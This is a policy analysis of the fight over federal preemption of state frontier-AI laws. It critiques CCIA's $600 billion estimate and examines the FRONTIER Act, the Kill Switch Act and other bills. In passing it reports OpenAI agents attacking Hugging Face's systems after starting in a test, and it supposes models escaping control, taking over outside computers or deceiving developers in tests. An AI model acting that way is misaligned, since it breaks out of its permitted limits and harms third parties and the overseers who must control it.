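CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws in general would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

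The smaller part, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He assumes that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 percent, and multiplies this by the 15 percent productivity gain that CCIA's own research found among workers who use AI. Contractors would then become 3 percent more productive and pass all the savings on to the government.

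Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 percent figure. His multiplication is also correct only if another 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and that number rises by 20 percent, only eight more start, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this part of the estimate has a much larger problem. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener takes the official GDP forecast for that year, $43.9 trillion, adds 1.5 percent and labels the result GDP with preemption. He makes similar adjustments for the earlier years and assumes the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of the extra output.

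The estimate therefore counts all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI as a benefit of preemption. It can be right only if AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 without preemption. If state laws instead reduced AI's economic benefits by a tenth, still a large loss, the extra tax revenue from preemption would be $56 billion. The total would then be $95 billion, even with the original figure for contracts.

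Wagener calls his estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four he considered. He attributes too much of AI's benefits to preemption, though, and a low forecast of those benefits doesn't correct that. He also leaves out anything state laws might save by preventing fraud, accidents or more serious harm.

Six months earlier, Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That version estimated a larger saving on contracts, $65 billion, but only $204 billion in extra tax revenue. The total more than doubled in the later version, mainly because he chose a different growth forecast. Neither version measured how a state law had affected anyone's use of AI.

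The estimate also comes from an interested party. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, and these companies would benefit from preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Different state rules could still cost businesses money. A better study would compare how quickly businesses adopted AI in states with and without a particular law.

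### How many state bills concern frontier developers

CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, as evidence of how fragmented the rules are. The 131 include none of the three frontier laws, because the list CCIA used was last updated in July 2025, before any of them had been signed.

Few of the proposed bills dealt with frontier models either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) identified 210 bills that year that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Only 2.9 percent, or about six, mainly concerned frontier or foundation models.

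Most AI laws put no duties on private AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 laws enacted in 2025, slightly more than CCIA does, and finds that 26 of them place specific mandates on private developers or users of AI. Others set up study groups or regulated the government's own use of AI. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, considered only a few dozen of the 1,000 or so bills substantive regulation.

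Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. He found that 33 of them, from just 12 states, regulated AI developers or the businesses that use their products. He rejected the claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that fifty states were going in fifty directions.

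These counts also have limits. Frontier developers sell chatbots and other products, so they must follow many laws that don't mention frontier models. One Californian law may cost them more than a hundred study groups would. State legislators are also considering more AI bills, with over 1,500 under consideration in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). But a count of bills can't show whether any of them conflict, which a company complaining about a patchwork needs to show.

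### Why states want to keep their laws

The simplest argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a national one. "It just takes too long," said Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, dislikes a patchwork of state laws in principle and would welcome a strong federal law, but wants states to keep their powers until one exists.

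The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replies that only Congress can give companies certainty about how they may develop their products. He is right, but Congress would have to pass a law to provide it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in November that the House could still pass a bill this year. All three speakers on the December panel, including Schruers, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law soon.

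State laws may make a federal law more likely, because they give companies a reason to want one. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a new moratorium on state AI laws will have a realistic chance of passing only if it includes some substantive federal policy. Without state laws, supporters of federal safety rules would have less to bargain with.

States can also try different rules. CSIS calls the states important test beds and says legislators have moved towards a common set of duties but still disagree about outside evaluation. California considered requiring outside evaluators but chose to require disclosure instead, while Illinois made audits mandatory.

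Comparing states cannot show whether audits prevent disasters, because a frontier model is the same everywhere and an Illinois audit protects people in Ohio as much as people in Illinois. States can still learn what an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether companies cooperate. A federal law that suspended the Illinois requirement before the first audits in 2028 would end the trial without any results.

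Another argument for state rules is that fifty attorneys general from both parties are harder for a company to win over than a sole federal regulator. A Republican led the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, weeks before the president praised the industry's "self-policing".

Industry can capture state politicians too. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. CCIA worries instead that one hostile attorney general could frighten companies away from a whole category of AI tools. Congress could set one national rule and let states enforce it, as it did with food labelling. The risk of capture is therefore mainly a reason to have many enforcers, and it gives only limited support to letting states write their own rules.

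The strongest objection to preemption is that if Congress removes state frontier laws before it creates federal requirements, developers will have no legal duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. Under most proposals, they would still be subject to injury law and the ban on deceptive practices. But according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the 2025 moratorium was so badly worded that its exceptions would not have protected any state laws.

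The January coalition asked only for a limited period of preemption while Congress writes a lasting framework. A pause might stop states from adopting rules that Congress would later have to undo. But companies would have less reason to support a federal law once the state laws were gone, and they could lobby to extend the pause when it expired. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of one proposal. Three years ago, Biden's reporting order was about a month old and no state had a frontier law. Congress could avoid a period with neither state nor federal rules by leaving state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

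### What each side would leave to the other

The table compares the positions by what each would give to the federal government and to the states. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken several positions, so their rows show only the main ones.

| | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| National Governors Association | National and international risks from developing AI | Protecting residents and governing how people use AI |
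| 36 attorneys general | Regulation that doesn't ban state laws | Power to pass and enforce their own AI laws |
| 203 state lawmakers | No three-year freeze on state laws | Power to keep legislating |
| White House | One "minimally burdensome" standard | Child safety, data centres and their own use of AI |
| CCIA | A standard that companies can follow everywhere | Little that differs from it |
| EPIC | A law that matches the strongest state protections | Rules that don't directly conflict with it |
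| OpenAI | A repeatable process for reviewing models | A stronger SB 53, at least in California |
| Anthropic | Power to block unsafe releases | Transparency rules, if Congress doesn't set them |

The governors' position is the most ambitious attempt at a compromise. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced it on November 22 on behalf of a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Moore had formed the group in the autumn because he thought the federal government was failing to act. He called Trump's meeting with AI executives a "billionaire boys club", according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*.

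The council's principles also call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Under the principles, both levels of government should avoid duplication and rules that favour large companies over small ones.

The governors' division of AI into development and use creates a problem for state frontier laws. SB 53 regulates how companies develop dangerous models, and the governors would assign development to the federal government. But they also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, and they will judge any attempt to do so by their association's existing principles of federalism. Their division is a plausible basis for a deal, but it doesn't mean that states have agreed to give up their frontier laws.

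The governors also hope to make state laws more consistent, which would partly address the complaint about a patchwork, with no need for preemption. The three frontier laws already show that states can copy one another. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat, Monique Priestley, lead a task force of younger lawmakers that is trying to coordinate state AI policy in the same way.

Thirty-six state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress in late 2025 to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Trump had just asked Congress to include the ban in the annual defence bill, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported. The attorneys general did offer to work with Congress on regulation. In September 2026, 23 states went further and urged Congress to regulate AI, according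 to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze in a House draft called the Great American AI Act. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast. The draft was supposed to leave states free to regulate how people use AI, but a company could argue that a rule about chatbots for children is a rule about how developers train them. The signers make up less than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators.

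The companies' positions have changed over time. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. It later opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. Anthropic proposed transparency rules in 2025 that either a state or the federal government could adopt, so its plan didn't depend on a single national rule. CSIS was surprised that the proposal left out security measures to protect model weights.

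Both parties are divided. The White House wants to stop "fifty discordant" state laws (quoted in Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026), while Republicans such as Fiefia, Pennycuick, Braun and Cox want to protect at least some state powers. Conservative organisations also disagree with each other. Americans for Prosperity signed the January letter, but Hayden found no dangerous patchwork and would accept only carefully limited preemption.

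Among Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan worked with Obernolte on the June draft and its three-year freeze, and Governor Jared Polis of Colorado said he would prefer a federal framework to his own state's AI Act. Trahan has since moved towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance her new version without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

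### Polls, campaign money and the November elections

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The result doesn't show whether they favoured federal or state rules. The question also combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on frontier models.

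Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That suggests broad support for regulation but doesn't show whether people prefer federal or state rules. Many of the polls on preemption are commissioned by groups that have already taken a side, and the answers can depend heavily on whether the question mentions a "patchwork" or "protections".

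Both sides have also spent money on campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early commitments don't show what either side spent in total. Groups like these often run advertisements about other subjects, so a candidate's victory or defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of preemption.

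The elections changed who will make the decision. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, which may make it easier to pass frontier AI laws in those states. But many of their candidates campaigned on data centres and surveillance, which doesn't commit them to supporting a law like SB 53.

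Democrats also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Iowa's new attorney general will have to decide whether to keep pressing OpenAI for answers.

A Democratic majority in Congress makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely but doesn't guarantee a strict federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats are four short. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

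## How bills in Congress would divide the tasks

The new Congress will inherit several plans for frontier AI, some detailed and others little more than announcements. The most complete is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, with two more House members from each party. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

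The bill would give most of the rule-writing to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, and would give the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model. Private auditors would do much of the checking. Victims would get no new source of compensation and would still have to rely on injury law.

### Duties that grow with size

The 74-page text before the US House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

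- Any frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it did, register, and report regularly on the risks of models it uses internally.
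- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need an IVO to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

The bill's spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test misses, and vice versa. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and had $100 million in revenue would count as large under the bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large under SB 53 but not under the bill.

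The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation, including the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, but could not lower them. This limit is strange because developers keep getting more capability out of the same computing power. A dangerous model may eventually need fewer operations than the threshold, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

State laws let developers decide what their frameworks require. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The Under Secretary might be able to stop a company from satisfying the law by merely promising to "consider" outside review, but the extent of this power is uncertain. The bill mostly requires information about how a developer handles each subject, and the sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes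 the rulemaking power as "narrow".

The reporting rules are much stricter than the states'. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. A theft of weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

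In the San Francisco example, the company discovered on Monday, March 1, that hackers had copied its model's weights. The three state laws would normally not require it to report the theft until someone was hurt, but the FRONTIER Act would require a report by Thursday. If the company waited until March 22, when it learned of the hospital patient's death, it could owe up to $18 million, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and each day counts as a new violation. The federal penalties would also apply to smaller developers, which the states can't fine for failing to report an incident.

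State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and could then sue developers for breaking the federal law. They could seek an injunction or the same penalties that the US attorney general could seek. Explaining an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argued that it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

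But the US attorney general could block a state's case by suing over the same violation. A state could not sue while the federal suit was pending, and would have to pause any suit it had already filed. The state's suit would resume only if the federal one ended without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, agree on a small penalty and, if the courts treated the settlement as binding, prevent states from pursuing the same violation.

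### How the government could stop a model

Section 8 would create the first federal power written specifically to stop a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training, release or use inside the company. It could also block only one group of users or one kind of task. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement.

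That finding is easier to make than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be close. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could qualify. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the Secretary could act before a judge considered the question.

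Suppose a developer's new model starts taking over outside computers, and the Secretary acts on June 1:

1. On June 1, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has until June 11 to ask for an expedited hearing. It asks on June 5, so the Secretary must hold one and decide by July 5.
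3. If the Secretary decides on July 5 and does nothing more, the provisional order lapses on July 12. Without a hearing, it would have lasted the full 45 days, until July 16.
4. On July 10, the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, until October 8.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

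At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must show the developer the information behind it. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. The developer can't challenge a provisional order in court, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional, so in this example it would wait 39 days before a judge could review the order on any other grounds.

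After July 10, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, the only court allowed to hear such cases, and then appeal to the DC Circuit. To get the order overturned, the developer would now have to show that it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The model would stay suspended in the meantime unless the judge decided otherwise.

That is a long time for a company to have its main product off the market, but the order would be useless in an emergency if every lawsuit automatically paused it. These rules would also have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models in a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific reasons.

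Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but could do little about other people who had already downloaded the weights.

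The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, but could keep provisional orders from the public. Users might then learn why a model had disappeared only if the developer told them.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage improvised shutdowns like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. But an official could still use export controls, as before, by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign military. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

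### What counts as a "new" obligation

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new", and whether states could still enforce their frontier laws depends on what the word means.

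If "new" means later than the federal law, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would survive, but the states could not strengthen them in these areas. California could not adopt the broader definition of a reportable incident that Governor Newsom wants. Illinois's audit requirement would be harder to classify, because the state has already enacted it but companies don't have to start the audits until 2028.

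If "new" means additional to what federal law requires, much of each of the three laws would no longer apply. A state might keep a duty that exactly matched a federal one, but it could not set a different deadline or require an extra report.

In ordinary English, a duty that companies have had since January 2026 isn't new. But the sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they had in mind, and a preemption clause aimed at SB 53 would make little sense if it left that law untouched. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also reports that Trahan's office told a reporter the bill would "federalize" the three laws. Judges give the words of a statute more weight than its sponsors' explanations, so a developer that stopped following SB 53 because of the summary would be taking a risk.

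If the clause does displace existing laws, it would do so as soon as the bill took effect, but most federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, for example, California could no longer make developers publish frameworks or report incidents. The federal reporting system might not open until August 28, and developers would not need a federal framework or audit until March 1, 2028. The first IVO assessments would be due a year after the Under Secretary licensed an IVO with room for a client. Until then, companies would mainly have to publish reports on their new models, alert law enforcement within 24 hours to any incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and obey any emergency orders.

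Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption clause a "serious hole" in oversight because the market for auditors could take years to develop. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until the matching federal duties begin.

Carson also worries, with some reason, that the clause could bar state laws about ordinary harm to patients and consumers. The headings in section 9 refer to "frontier AI", but the definitions cover any "AI model", and the part on reporting covers "safety or security incidents" without limiting them to catastrophes. If a state required the developer of a small diagnostic model to report serious misdiagnoses, the developer could argue that section 9 bars the rule, even though the federal reporting duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. A court might use the headings to read the clause more narrowly,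 but Congress could easily remove the doubt by writing "frontier model" instead of "AI model".

Other state powers seem to fall outside the clause. The three areas do not include whistleblower protection, and the bill has none of its own, so California and Illinois could keep theirs. The areas also do not include state orders to shut down a model. Read literally, section 9 could stop California from asking a developer for a safety report but not from shutting down its model. The developer would argue that a state shutdown interferes with the federal emergency procedure, and might well win under conflict preemption. But the clause restricts the wrong power, because a Californian shutdown would affect people in Ohio far more than a Californian disclosure rule does.

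### What the savings clauses keep

Section 9 leaves states four kinds of authority:

- laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers;
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- laws protecting children from harm caused by the use of AI;
- rules for the state's own purchases and use of AI.

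The protection for general laws should cover negligence suits and California's unfair competition case against OpenAI. But it limits only section 9, so a developer could still argue, as Honda did over airbags, that a particular claim conflicts with another part of the federal scheme.

A state law making AI developers strictly liable would not qualify as a general law, because it would single them out. It would probably survive anyway, because paying damages is not a disclosure, audit or incident report.

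Under the exception for purchasing, California could refuse to buy from any developer that had not passed an outside audit, even if it could no longer require the audit by law. A developer could decline the business, but large states buy a lot of software, so the exception may still give them some influence over developers.

### From a freeze to a floor

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader plan, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan published this 269-page discussion draft on June 4, and it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At least two of the affected laws are not mainly about catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that the freeze would have covered a Californian law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and parts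 of another on labelling AI-generated content.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that the draft contained the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but that its preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the same complaint, telling Mollenkamp that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

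In response, the FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three subjects, but it dropped the June draft's time limit. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, had criticised a three-year clause in the frontier bill on December 1, but that clause was in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules until Congress changed the law, and Fiefia would presumably object to that even more.

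On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9 into a floor. The federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast. The effect will depend heavily on how the bill text, which she has not yet released, compares state and federal protections.

Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours, but only if someone has been hurt. The proposed federal deadline is 72 hours, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The state rule has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

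A court could compare the state and federal rules one element at a time, which would give the public the benefit of both. If a developer learned at noon on Monday that its model had escaped and killed someone, it would then have to tell the state by noon on Tuesday and the Commerce Department by noon on Thursday. If the model had escaped without hurting anyone, only the Thursday deadline would apply.

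But if the court had to decide which rule was more protective as a whole, it would have no good way to weigh a faster warning about a few incidents against a slower warning about many. If it chose the federal rule, the state would lose its 24-hour deadline for fatal incidents, and only developers would benefit, because they would have one fewer report to file.

The existing state laws raise the same problem. SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill on reporting, because it gives developers 15 days to report an incident and usually requires a report only if someone was injured. But its framework duties cover some companies that the federal bill would not, namely those with high revenue and low AI spending.

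An ordinary federal floor avoids the need to compare state and federal rules, because a weaker state rule does no harm if anyone who follows it must still follow the federal one. If Congress still wants to remove weaker state rules to reduce paperwork, it should specify that courts compare individual duties, not whole laws. It should also think carefully before letting the Under Secretary decide which rules are weaker, since the Under Secretary would answer to an administration that might oppose state AI laws in general.

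### An office without a budget

Nearly every duty in the FRONTIER Act depends on an Under Secretary, a position the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would fill the position without Senate confirmation. The bill doesn't set up an office, provide for staff or authorise money. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of their registration.

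In her first 180 days, she would have to write rules on frameworks, on the licensing of IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework are significant, and take public comments on all of them. She would also have to build a secure system for incident reports. By comparison, Commerce could not finish one simpler reporting rule in the last four months of the Biden administration. After the 180 days, she would have to recruit people who could judge the IVOs.

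The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI either, and it leaves out the $100 million a year that the June draft proposed for CAISI. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills for different committees, so another of those bills could provide the money. But the FRONTIER Act could pass without that money, and states might then lose their rules while the federal office was too small to replace them.

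The bill also never requires the Secretary to stop a model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVOs' referrals, which would make inaction easier to notice than it is now, but only the Secretary could order a model stopped.

The consumer group Public Knowledge supports the bill despite these weaknesses. It argued that frontier AI needs binding rather than voluntary rules, both before and after release, as quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill would improve on a federal system with no reporting duty. Whether it would improve on SB 53 and its copies depends heavily on section 9 and on money that Congress has not yet provided.

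### A safety outline, a kill switch and a ban

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, with Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, released the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's revision. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government could stop models that posed "a serious and immediate danger", though the announcement doesn't name the official who would decide. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants it to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the wording.

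The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require this, so a company ordered to stop a model might have no reliable way to do it. DHS would have 90 days to write the rules. After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, it could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

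The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so a company could sell its most capable model for months before the bill applied, unless DHS treated it as a new version of an existing product.

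The bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have required OpenAI to report that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems, but a bill inspired by the attack should clearly cover it.

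A sensible reason to exclude tests is that testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and DHS would learn little from a report every time they succeed. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exclusion, which covers only a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception, so a loss of control would count even if it began in a test.

S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, go much further than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer go ahead until the government finds a danger. The Sanders and Casar bills would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safeguards (Kyler, 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*).

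That approach is appealing if a model could escape its developer's control, because an order to stop it might come too late. But a ban needs a definition that officials can apply before the forbidden system exists, and a company may not know what a model can do until after training it. An American ban also would not directly affect models trained elsewhere.

On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own outline for a law, in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he would instead require risk assessments before training, let the government block models that fail independent tests, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. His plan would restrict developers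 more than the FRONTIER Act, which has no waiting period or test that a model must pass before release. Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

The table shows who would carry each task under the four congressional proposals.

| | Sets the rules | Checks compliance | Stops a dangerous model | Pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimums; developers write their own frameworks | Auditors and IVOs; federal and state attorneys general enforce | Commerce Secretary | Developers, if they lose under existing injury law; IVOs almost never |
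| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government; states may require more | Outside reviewers and the government | Federal government, in an emergency | No new arrangement announced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | DHS, with the help of company reports | DHS gives the order; companies must be able to obey it | No new arrangement announced |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Congress, then a new Department of AI | Probably the new department | Congress, through the ban and the pause | No new arrangement announced |

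Members of Congress have given far more thought to stopping a model than to paying for the damage. These bills would fine developers, but victims would not automatically receive any of the money. Negotiations in the Senate might change that. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties could introduce a safety bill within days. In November, Kyler said Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a framework that would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do. That framework could entitle victims to damages, or it could only add another duty enforced by fines.

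### Where the bills stand

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The FRONTIER Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped that a package combining it with other parts of the June draft would get a hearing in November and a vote in December. No hearing appears to have taken place by the end of November. The Kill Switch Act is still in the Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu thinks the House could pass it before the session ends.

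Lieu will have more influence in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He has rejected a federal ceiling on state rules and is writing another bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure, that would also let states go further. With Trahan, Jacobs and Lieu all proposing a federal floor, the new House is unlikely to pass section 9 as Obernolte introduced it. The White House still wants a single national standard, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

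The two sides may find it easier to agree on the duties than on the states' role. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. House Democrats also have to decide which committee will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.
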